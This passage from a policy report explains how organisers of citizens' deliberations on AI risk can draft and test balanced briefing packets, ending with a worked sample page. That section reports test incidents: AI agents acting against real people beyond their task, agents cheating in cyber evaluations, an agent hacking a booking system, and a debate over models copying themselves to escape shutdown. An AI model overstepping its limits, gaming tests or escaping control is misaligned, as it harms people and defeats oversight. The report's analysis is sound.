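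If participants haven't received the packet yet, a short postponement may be worthwhile. The organiser can also invite the absent group to write or check its own side's pages without rejoining the committee or endorsing the rest. If the group refuses, it could nominate an outsider to do this instead. Participants would then see that side's argument, but the organiser would still lack the group's approval.

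If a group refuses to take part, the organiser should tell participants before they hear about it on the news. Half a page would be enough to name the group, give its reasons in its own words and print the organiser's reply. The organiser should also delete any statement that all sides reviewed or approved the text.

An open record of unresolved objections would let everyone else check whether a side's complaints are reasonable. The Market Research Standards Board said Opinion Leader should have recorded what changed, when, who changed it, at whose request and why. Suppose a packet on AI includes the sentence "Companies test their systems for dangerous abilities before release." A campaigner asks the drafters to add that the companies decide which results are acceptable. A company's reviewer objects that this sounds sinister. The chair keeps the addition because it is true and relevant, and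 records that the company still disagrees. If the company later walks out over this sentence, readers can decide whether it had a good reason.

The organiser should publish the record with the packet, before participants meet, and include the objections of people who have left. But reviewers who know that the public will read their comments may write for their supporters instead of the drafters. Releasing the comments only once the text is final would reduce this temptation.

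Sometimes the organiser should cancel. If every sceptic has left a deliberation on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and nobody they trust will check their case, the organiser can't honestly offer participants both sides. It could still ask people what they would do if the danger were real, as long as it states that assumption in the title and when it reports the results.

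## How the text affects participants and how its balance can be tested

Reviewers may argue for months over a packet that participants read in an evening, and whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much the packet affects what participants think. Several research teams have tried to separate the effect of reading from the effect of discussion, and their results differ.

### Reading and discussion

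In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland, Australia. The jurors spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest. They filled in questionnaires at the start, after the information phase and at the end. Their attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads.

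However, the information phase was very different from reading a packet. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes a visit to the road followed by two days of hearing witnesses. Jurors could confer for up to 20 minutes before questioning each witness, so they were already discussing the issue during this phase.

Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, surveyed 47 people on three Scottish juries about wind farms. The jurors heard witnesses on one Saturday, had a handbook to read at home, and met again on a Saturday two or three weeks later to discuss the issue. On a scale from −12 to 12, average support for wind power fell by 3.1 points on the witness day, 0.02 points between the meetings and 0.8 points on the discussion day.

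The handbook may still have influenced jurors, since an average can hide people moving in opposite directions. Jurors received it after hearing the witnesses, and reading it was optional, so the result is weak evidence of how a packet would affect people who read it before hearing anyone speak.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a better-controlled test, run during a 2002 deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. All 133 participants received briefing materials on expanding a local airport and on sharing property-tax revenue between towns. Half of the 16 small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the others discussed taxes first. After this first discussion, when participants had received materials on both issues but discussed only one, they all answered questions about both.

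The materials alone seem to have changed opinions on taxes very little. On a scale from −1 to 1, support for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing over local control rose by 0.31 in the groups that had discussed taxes and fell by 0.01 in those that had not. Opinions on the airport changed less overall, and most of the change seems to have happened before participants arrived. Farrar and colleagues point out that the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so people probably had firmer views on the airport.

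This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discussion either, because participants also questioned a panel of experts in each session. It also can't show how much of the earlier change came from the briefing materials, since participants talked to family and friends before the event.

Muhlberger and Weber (2006), in *Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project*, found that reading affected participants' knowledge more than discussion did. In 2004 they brought 568 Pittsburgh residents together for a day to consider policies on local schools. Everyone had two 40-minute reading sessions. After each one, some participants discussed the issues face to face, some discussed them online, and others thought about them alone. Neither kind of discussion significantly raised scores on a knowledge test at the end of the day.

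Muhlberger and Weber conclude that participants learned from the reading, but the researchers didn't test knowledge beforehand, because the questions might have affected how people read. Participants who opened more of the materials scored somewhat higher, although they may have known more to begin with.

Two other studies found that information alone had less effect on opinions than deliberation. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that giving people information had no significant effect by itself, while deliberation did change opinions. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2011 Irish forum in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but changed their opinions less.

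These results would be consistent if people learned facts from reading but mostly changed their minds when they heard from witnesses or one another. However, the New Haven results suggest that people can also learn a good deal at the event itself. Participants who had discussed taxes improved their scores on questions about revenue sharing by 40 percentage points, compared with 6 points for those who had only received the materials. There were just two such questions, so the gap may be unreliable.

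None of these experiments tested the effects of a slanted packet. Slant could also carry over into the discussion, since the packet sets the agenda.

Reviewing the text is still worthwhile, but an organiser who spends four months on the packet and one afternoon choosing speakers has probably given the speakers too little attention. This is especially true for AI if the arguments about losing control of it are as unfamiliar to participants as New Haven's taxes were, because opinions will then change mostly at the event.

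### Participants' ratings

The easiest way to test balance is to ask participants. After the 2021 America in One Room poll on climate and energy, a webinar attendee asked how the organisers had kept their materials and experts unbiased. In its written reply, Stanford University mentioned vetting by diverse experts and said that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants".

Among participants, 83% said the briefing materials were valuable in clarifying their positions, including 88% of Democrats, 80% of Republicans and 75% of independents. But one-sided materials can also help people clarify their positions. The organisers told another questioner that they had asked separately whether each part of the event was balanced, and those answers would have been better evidence of balance.

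Participants can spot loaded words, a hostile summary of their own views or an argument with no reply, but they can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. Someone new to the subject might give full marks for balance to a packet on AI risk whose sceptical page left out the best sceptical argument.

An overall rating can also hide one side's complaint. If two-thirds of participants arrive worried about AI and 95% of them call the packet balanced, while only half of the sceptical third agree, the overall figure is still 80%. Stanford's breakdown by party is useful for climate policy, but for AI the organiser should group participants by how likely they considered a catastrophe before reading anything.

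The organiser could also ask participants to rate the packet's balance twice. After the final survey, participants would read the strongest arguments that reviewers had wanted to add but the drafters had left out, say whether the packet should have included them, and rate its balance again. If many participants lowered their rating, the first one was too generous. This test wouldn't reveal missing arguments that the reviewers had also overlooked.

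### Which way opinions move

Critics on both the left and the right have suspected deliberative forums of steering participants. If organisers were doing this, the results of many deliberative polls might lean in one direction. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for such a pattern in 65 survey statements from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark.

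Coders who didn't know what the researchers expected to find rated each statement on several scales, such as how liberal or conservative it was. The researchers then compared these ratings with the change in support for each statement. The change had almost no correlation with liberalism (0.02) and a modest correlation with cosmopolitan views (0.21), which favour looking at issues across national borders. The correlations with egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist (0.11) views were weak enough to be due to chance.

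The pattern was stronger for the 25 statements about facts, such as whether free trade creates jobs, with correlations of 0.43 for cosmopolitan views and 0.53 for collectivist ones. Gastil and colleagues divided the statements only after seeing their first results, and 25 is a small sample. But the finding matters for AI because the central dispute is about what AI will do, and a packet may most easily shift opinions on that kind of question.

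The study could easily have missed a small political bias. Stanford had published only the statements on which opinion changed significantly, and Gastil and colleagues warn that a sample of 65 can reveal only fairly strong patterns. Some statements also came from the same poll, so one slanted packet could have affected several.

Fishkin and Luskin had argued five years earlier that deliberative polling does not bias opinions. They found that characteristics such as age and education explained almost none of the change in opinions, and that the participants who knew most at the end accounted for most of it. This is reassuring about biases such as educated participants persuading everyone else, but less so about the briefing packet, because a slanted text might also have the most effect on those who learned it best. Thompson and colleagues cite another study of deliberative polls that found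 no link between gaining knowledge and changing opinions.

More recent evidence suggests that deliberation doesn't always move people to the left. Maier and Bächtiger (2024), in *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, had almost 300 Germans take part in a short online exercise about political rights for foreigners. Those who already had negative views tended to become more sceptical.

How a discussion is run can also change opinions. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) reports an experiment in Geneva in which opinions changed most when participants did not have to take a position at the outset. Those participants showed no sign of having learned anything, and group influence mattered most.

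The direction of opinion change at a single event is very weak evidence of whether the material was balanced. In Scotland, the same witnesses spoke in Helensburgh, where a developer was planning a wind farm, and in Aberfeldy, which already had one nearby. Support for wind power fell by 7 points on the witness day in Helensburgh and by only 1 in Aberfeldy. An observer who saw only the Helensburgh event might have accused the witnesses of bias, a charge that the result in Aberfeldy would have done little to support.

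If participants in an AI deliberation became more worried, the packet might have been slanted, or it might have fairly presented alarming evidence. Choosing between these explanations requires a view on how dangerous AI is. A pattern across dozens of packets by different organisers would be more informative but would take years to collect.

### Asking each side whether it recognises its case

In a recognition test, people on each side read the page that presents their case and say whether they would have put it that way. This tests balance directly. It works best with people who haven't served on the advisory committee, because a reviewer who has negotiated a paragraph for weeks may accept wording just to be finished with it.

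Counting the arguments on each side is easier but can miss obvious problems. Matthews (2007), in *Did the deliberation deliver?*, examined the packet for a Europe-wide deliberative poll. Politicians ranging from a Eurosceptic to an EU supporter had checked it. For each policy, the drafters gave three points in favour and three against but included few facts to support either side. One chart combined five other areas of the EU budget into a single slice, which made farm subsidies look like the second-largest part. A critic of farm subsidies would probably have noticed this straight away.

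People might reject a fair page hoping to get a more flattering one. To make this less likely, the organiser could ask a prominent sceptic to write the sceptical case at the same length as the drafters' version, then show both to 20 other sceptics without saying who wrote which. Each would try to pick out the page written by a fellow sceptic. If they were all guessing, 15 or more would be right only about 2% of the time, so that result would suggest that the drafters had missed something. The organiser would then ask how they could tell, since the pages might differ only in style.

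A lower score wouldn't prove that the drafters had succeeded, because 20 readers are too few to detect small differences. The worried side's page needs its own test, which might catch an omission like the one in the sceptics' 2023 summary of the worried case.

People on each side of the debate can recognise their own case in a text that ordinary readers don't understand. The organiser could therefore ask members of the public to read the text and write down each side's main argument, then have people from each side mark the answers about their own case. This would show what readers took from the text, whereas convincingness scores like those in the Maryland surveys measure how persuasive readers found it.

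Recognition tests don't establish whether either case is true. They also miss groups nobody invited, such as people who think talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. They don't cover the background page, which doesn't belong to any side.

### Giving random groups different versions

The background page is easier to check with a split-sample test, in which the organiser gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a text and compares their answers. *How framing impacts attitudes about electoral rights for non-resident citizens* describes a similar survey experiment in five European countries. Arguments about costs and benefits affected support for letting citizens abroad vote. Moral arguments about democratic inclusion worked better in countries that already gave such citizens extensive rights, so an organiser can't assume that results from one country will apply in another.

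For a packet on AI, both versions of the background page could contain the same paragraphs in a different order. Version A would open with present harms, such as biased hiring software and fake videos, and end with loss of control. Version B would open with loss of control and end with present harms. Before receiving the packet, after reading it and at the end of the event, participants would say whether they agreed with the statement "The government should act now to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI." The main outcome would be the percentage who agreed after reading but before any discussion.

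Suppose 50% agree after reading version A and 60% after reading version B. The number of people needed for each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the order makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point difference. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the answers vary, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. The test therefore needs about 770 people altogether, more than most deliberations have.

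The table shows the smallest difference that the organisers of several past deliberations could have detected by the same standard if they had split participants evenly between two versions. The figures apply if about half of the participants agreed with the statement.

| Deliberation | Participants | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish wind farm juries, combined | 47 | 41 |
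| New Haven poll, 2002 | 133 | 24 |
| French climate convention | 150 | 23 |
| Korean reactor poll, 2017 | 471 | 13 |
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 12 |
| America in One Room on climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | 9 |

An ordinary citizens' assembly has too few participants to reveal anything but a very large effect. A few deliberations have far more. Thompson and colleagues, for example, mention a set of 19 American town halls with 2,793 participants.

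The organiser can run the test with fewer people by adjusting for the answer each person gave before reading. If answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.6, the test would need about 36% fewer people, or roughly 490 in total. The 2019 America in One Room poll would then have been just large enough.

Measuring the effect at the end of the event is harder, because people in the same small group influence one another. If the organiser gave each group of ten a single version, and differences between groups accounted for 5% of the variation in opinions, the test would need 45% more people, or about 1,120 before any adjustment for earlier answers. Muhlberger and Weber found that differences between groups accounted for far less than 1% of the variation in knowledge, which would add about four people. But opinions may spread through a group more easily than facts.

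An organiser can avoid most of these problems by testing the page on a separate online sample a few months earlier, while the drafters can still change the text. A sample of 770 readers is realistic, since the Maryland survey of 2024 had 3,610 respondents. The test can show which choices are worth arguing about, though not whether an effect lasts through a weekend of discussion.

Farrar and colleagues point out that testing different versions on the participants themselves can give some of them a worse version of the event, which leaves fewer people to show what participants think after the best one. In New Haven everyone eventually discussed both issues, and in the AI example everyone would read the same paragraphs. Leaving an important argument out of half the copies at a real event would be harder to justify.

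If the ten-point difference appeared, the organiser would know that the order mattered but not which order was fair, because neither 50% nor 60% is the correct level of support. The organiser could give each version to half the participants, as the Korean committee did with the two sides' chapters, so that neither order affects the whole sample.

Even if readers of the two versions showed no difference, the page could still be slanted. With 385 readers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way, so a difference of five points could easily go unnoticed. Both versions might also share a fault. If neither explained why sceptics expect people to notice the danger in time, changing the order of the paragraphs would not reveal the omission.

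### Whether framing can be removed

The order of paragraphs is one example of framing, which means presenting a subject in a way that emphasizes some parts of it over others. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one response would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die.

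Some critics say that drafters can't remove framing and can only make it visible. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, which every writer has to do. A packet on AI has to put some topic first, and even a page of statistics leaves most statistics out. On this view, reviewers who approve a text as neutral have only agreed on a frame they share, and participants would be better off if drafters disclosed their choices and who objected to them.

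Telling participants about framing is a good idea, but some frames are still fairer than others. "200 will be saved and 400 will die" is still a frame, but it is less misleading than either half alone. Drafters can often improve a page by putting two frames side by side.

Defenders of deliberation reply that discussion weakens framing effects. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), using articles about campaign finance that emphasised different considerations. The articles' effect disappeared when people discussed the issue with others who had read a different article, but persisted when everyone in the conversation had read the same one.

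Participants in a deliberation usually all read the same packet. They also bring different frames of their own, which may be enough to offset the packet's frame on a familiar subject such as immigration. Many will have few frames of their own for thinking about losing control of AI, so the packet's may be the only one the group has.

The Australian jury shows that deliberation can weaken one frame and strengthen another. Campaigners had long presented the Bloomfield Track either as a threat to coral reefs or as a lifeline for isolated communities. Jurors began to doubt the first claim when witnesses told them research had found no damage to the reefs, and the second when they learned the government was improving another road. Niemeyer and Blamey credit the jury with discounting slogans that had dominated the public argument.

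But the jurors' bus ran late on the first day and had to turn back before it reached the communities that used the road. The jurors got out on the road's steepest section, surrounded by rainforest. Niemeyer and Blamey think that standing there made some jurors more concerned about the environment. Closing the road went from one of the least popular options at the start to the most popular by the end. Nobody knows which option the jurors would have preferred if they had met the residents instead.

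Druckman and Nelson's result suggests mixing readers of the two versions of the AI page in every small group, so that people who started with present harms talk to people who started with loss of control. This would probably make the discussion fairer, but organisers could not then measure the effect of the two versions at the end of the event, because every group would have heard both. They could still compare the versions after the reading, before discussion began.

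## A worked page on whether AI could cause a catastrophe

The sample page in this section is an illustration made for this report, and no organiser has used it. Suppose the drafters of a packet on AI have written eight sentences under the title "Could AI cause a catastrophe?"

1. Definition: "An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI kills more than a million people, causes over $100 billion of damage or does comparable harm to society."
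2. Measured capability: "AI can break into well-defended computer networks without human help."
3. Test of behaviour: "In a government test, AI agents went rogue and attacked real people."
4. Expert worry: "Experts warn that nobody could switch off a powerful AI after its release."
5. Expert doubt: "Other experts say this is impossible."
6. Conditional claim: "If AI keeps improving at its current rate, it will soon carry out major cyberattacks by itself."
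7. Comparison: "AI poses risks that nobody would tolerate from aircraft, medicines or nuclear power stations."
8. Urgency: "Governments have only months to act."

The advisory committee is also imaginary. Most of its members' objections come from material published in 2026 by people in each camp and by the researchers who ran the tests. None of those people was commenting on these sentences.

### Sentences both sides could accept

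The drafters took their definition from the Delphi study of 272 experts. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that people reason from AI hacking everything to AI controlling everything to AI killing everyone. A sceptic who agreed with him would not want one word to cover both an expensive cyberattack and a million deaths, because it would lead readers to make the same jump.

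A worried reviewer would object that something is missing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, fears AI that people cannot switch off, and the definition doesn't mention losing control. The drafters could meet both objections by narrowing the definition in one place and widening it in another:

> In this packet, "catastrophe" means that AI kills more than a million people, or that people permanently lose control of AI systems capable of killing that many. A later page covers expensive damage, such as that caused by large cyberattacks.

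Both reviewers could approve this definition, since doing so doesn't commit them to a view on how likely the event is. But the worried side could then no longer cite the Delphi study's estimates of 10% or more, which used the broader definition. According to MIT, the risks that stayed above 10% even with sensible precautions by governments and companies included environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Few readers would expect a figure for AI catastrophe to include these.

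The capability sentence comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. In the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the results do not reflect public use, because it had disabled the models' safeguards.

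A sceptic could find further objections among AISI's own caveats, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarises. Nobody was on duty to respond to the attack. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most companies. A worried reviewer could reply from the same list that bigger budgets, better software or a human guide might improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. The repair is to say who tested what, and to include caveats in both directions:

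> On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had broken into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. They succeeded in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models an easier start. More money or human help could make such models more effective.

The new version is nearly seven times as long as the old one. Expanding every sentence that much would turn the page into a chapter, so the drafters will have to choose which facts to expand.

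The sentence about agents going rogue describes an incident that AISI disclosed in August. AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, with internet access deliberately switched on. Some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects to AI companies describing "rogue" behaviour as inevitable. A sceptic could add that AISI had disabled the developers' cyber filters. CyberScoop reports that AISI admits its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. A worried reviewer would answer that AISI had not anticipated anything so severe. According to SecurityBrief UK, some agents went beyond the task even when they could have solved it legitimately. The models did not escape their research environment, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

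The security expert Bruce Schneier offers another word for such incidents. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he calls them "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in a way nobody wanted. The article's example is an agent in Australia that was supposed to reserve a place in a gym class and hacked the booking system to remove somebody else. "Rogue" suggests an agent that has turned against its user, and "genie-like" suggests one that is trying too hard to help. The drafters can avoid choosing between them by reporting only what the agents did:

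> In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that some AI agents had gone beyond a hacking exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The testers had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, but had not expected anything so serious. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

A worried reviewer might still say that this looks like a single accident. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The page could add a sentence about the September result, provided it includes the word "simulations".

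The conditional claim fails because "current rate", "soon" and "major" could mean almost anything. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute measures cyber tasks by how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued for a year, the length would grow by a factor of

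2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9.

In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would give a factor of only 2.8. A sceptic could point to this difference, and to AISI's statement that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. A worried reviewer could reply that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already beaten both trends, and that AISI's cap on computing understates what models can do. They could probably agree on this:

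> The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold in a year. Two newer models show faster improvement. The tasks were narrow, and nobody knows whether the trend will last.

The sceptic accepts only the arithmetic here, and can go on doubting that the trend will continue.

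### Views that need a name

The sentences on expert worry and expert doubt can't become statements of fact, because they contradict each other. They need names, reasons and a date:

> A September 2026 news article reported two opposing views. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said people could not "unplug" the most advanced models after release, because a model would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models escaping in this way, because they need supercomputers found almost only in data centres.

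This pair works better than most because the two men disagree about the same thing, and readers can see what would settle it. Tait's reason would fail if a copy of the model could run on ordinary computers, and Coxon's would fail otherwise.

The worried reviewer would complain that citing only one former employee makes a common fear look eccentric, and might want to add the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Adding them to this paragraph would be misleading because they were not endorsing Coxon's claim about copying, but their letter could have its own sentence. The sceptic could make a similar complaint about citing only Tait, whom Johnson presents as one of many security professionals with similar doubts.

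The worried reviewer could also object that Tait was talking about the largest current models. Over the summer AISI found that leading models anyone can download were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The reviewer could add that the quoted remark doesn't cover a model that copies itself into somebody else's data centre. These are good arguments, but they belong in the worried side's chapter, because putting them straight after Tait's view would give that side the last word on a page that is supposed to be neutral.

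### Sentences that remain in dispute

The last two sentences are harder to fix by attribution. The comparison with aircraft and nuclear power comes from the team behind the Delphi study. MIT writes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks. It adds that aviation and medicine have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, while AI has little comparable.

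Sceptics would choose a different comparison. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents and restrict what they may do. He calls the trade-offs involved "a familiar cybersecurity challenge". Readers who think of AI as a nuclear reactor will probably want it licensed before anyone switches it on, while those who think of it as an office network will want better passwords and monitoring. Because the choice of comparison so strongly affects which policy readers favour, the drafters should move this sentence to the worried side's chapter and let sceptics put Hartman's comparison in theirs.

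Another problem with the urgency sentence is that "months" might refer to any of several warnings. Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said AI would transform cyber attack and defence in months, not years. In September Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the entire internet. In November NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Only Amodei's warning describes something close to a catastrophe as the page now defines it.

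Ciaran Martin replied that Amodei's was "not a credible warning", because it did not explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. The packet could print the two disputed sentences like this, the first in the worried side's chapter and the second on the shared page:

| Disputed sentence | Worried reviewers object | Sceptical reviewers object |
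|---|---|---|
| "AI poses risks that nobody would tolerate from aircraft, medicines or nuclear power stations." | This is too mild. Those industries also have binding safety standards, and AI has very few. | The size of the risk is an opinion, not a measurement. Controlling AI agents is a familiar problem in computer security. |
| "Governments have only months to act." | This is too vague. Dario Amodei has warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027. | Amodei has not explained how they would do it, or how they would escape detection. |

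The worried objection to the second sentence gives a date because readers would count a period such as "6 to 12 months" from the day they read it. Amodei published the warning on 12 September 2026, so it covers March to September 2027. Someone who read "within 6 to 12 months" in a packet in March 2027 would think the earliest deadline was September, not March.

### How a summer sentence misleads by winter

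Suppose the assembly meets on 12 December 2026 and the organiser follows Elliott's six-month schedule. The drafters start in July, the committee approves the text in October, the printer receives it in November, and participants have it by 5 December. In July a careful drafter writes, "AI can break into small, weakly defended networks, but no test has shown that it can break into well-defended ones."

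That was a fair summary at the time. In April, AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The table shows the results of AISI's tests on simulated networks over the year.

| Reported in 2026 | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts |
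| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeds in 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, also small and undefended | The newer version succeeds in 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | Zero Energy, with strong security | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished |

Participants would therefore receive the packet four days after its sentence went out of date. Someone who believed the sentence would think companies with good security had little to worry about, and might vote accordingly.

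Starting the sentence with "As of July 2026" would keep it true, but this would protect the drafters more than the readers, because most people assume that a packet they receive in December describes the world in December.

The drafters could not have relied on a forecast either. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

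A drafter could also easily overcorrect by replacing the July sentence with "AI can now break into any well-defended network", which would be misleading too. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat AISI's network, solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This is compatible with AISI's result because AISI's network was simulated, some of its Windows protections were off and its software lacked the latest security updates.

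Sentences about real attacks can become outdated even faster. On 22 September, Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in security patches. On 3 November, experts had still seen no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen such a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A sceptic would want to add that, according to the same announcement, none of the weaknesses the attackers used was new.

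### A dated correction sheet

A dated, one-page correction sheet, sent with the packet or soon after, is more practical for the organiser than repeatedly reopening the whole packet, because every change invites reviewers to resume old arguments. The sheet should cover only facts published since sign-off that make a sentence false or seriously misleading. Any new arguments would have to come from the speakers.

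For the December assembly, the sheet might read:

> Correction, 4 December 2026. The last sentence on page 4 is out of date. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Worried reviewers add that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer, while sceptical reviewers point out that, in another company's tests, one of these models made no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

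The correction sheet should be approved by the person both sides accepted at the outset to settle factual disputes and by one named reviewer from each side, each with a deputy in case they are travelling. The drafters would have a day to write the correction, and the two reviewers would have 48 hours to answer. Neither reviewer could block it, but each could correct a mistake and add one sentence. If a reviewer failed to reply, the sheet would go out with a note saying so. The sponsor would not be involved.

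On that timetable, a result published on 1 December reaches participants with the packet on the 5th. News that breaks later could go out by email until two days before the meeting. After that, the person who settles factual disputes should announce any further news in the opening session and give each side a minute to comment. An assembly that meets over several weekends could have a new sheet before each weekend.

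Somebody will want to put official language on the sheet. A worried reviewer might ask for the phrase "a major step change", from the title of the NCSC's response to the December test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That is the agency's judgement, so the sheet would need to attribute it. The same reviewer might point out that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, when in August it had rated earlier models only "High". OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model that can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, but most people would take the word to mean an emergency. The sheet should include OpenAI's definition or leave the word out.

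Corrections may also lean to one side even if each is fair. The news covers a model that beats a new test but not another month without a catastrophe, so a sheet made up only of what reviewers send in will tend to be alarming. The organiser could reduce this by having someone check every dated sentence in the packet two weeks before the meeting, including those that nobody has complained about. That check would pick up the NCSC's finding that attackers were using old weaknesses as well as its finding that they were attacking more.

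Some reviewers will know about a result before they are allowed to discuss it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, so a reviewer who worked there might have known for more than two weeks that the sentence on page 4 would soon mislead people. Such reviewers should be able to tell the organiser that a sentence may soon be out of date, without explaining why. The drafters could then prepare a more cautious version.

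In a deliberative poll, it is also hard to tell whether the deliberation or the news changed participants' views. On Elliott's schedule, they would have answered the first questionnaire in October and might have been more worried by mid-December for either reason. A control group that answered the same questions on the same dates would also have seen the news, so the organiser could compare the two groups.

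### Limits of the example

One author wrote both the page and the objections, which makes agreement look easier than it is. The imaginary reviewers also considered each sentence separately, while real reviewers trade concessions on one sentence for concessions on another. A worried reviewer might accept the narrower definition and the removal of the 10% figure only if the sceptic dropped an objection to the sentence about agents acting against real people. The resulting page might satisfy both reviewers but be worse than the version above, because they would have traded changes instead of judging each on its merits.

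The example also focuses heavily on hacking, where testers had published detailed results and named experts had argued about them. It doesn't cover biological weapons or explain how a break-in at a company could lead to a million deaths. A sceptic might accept these omissions, but a worried reviewer would want at least one more page to cover them.

Even the sentences that both sides could accept may not help participants much. They are a definition, two test reports and some arithmetic about a trend. Someone who read only those four would know a fair amount about how AI models behave on simulated networks, but still wouldn't know whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
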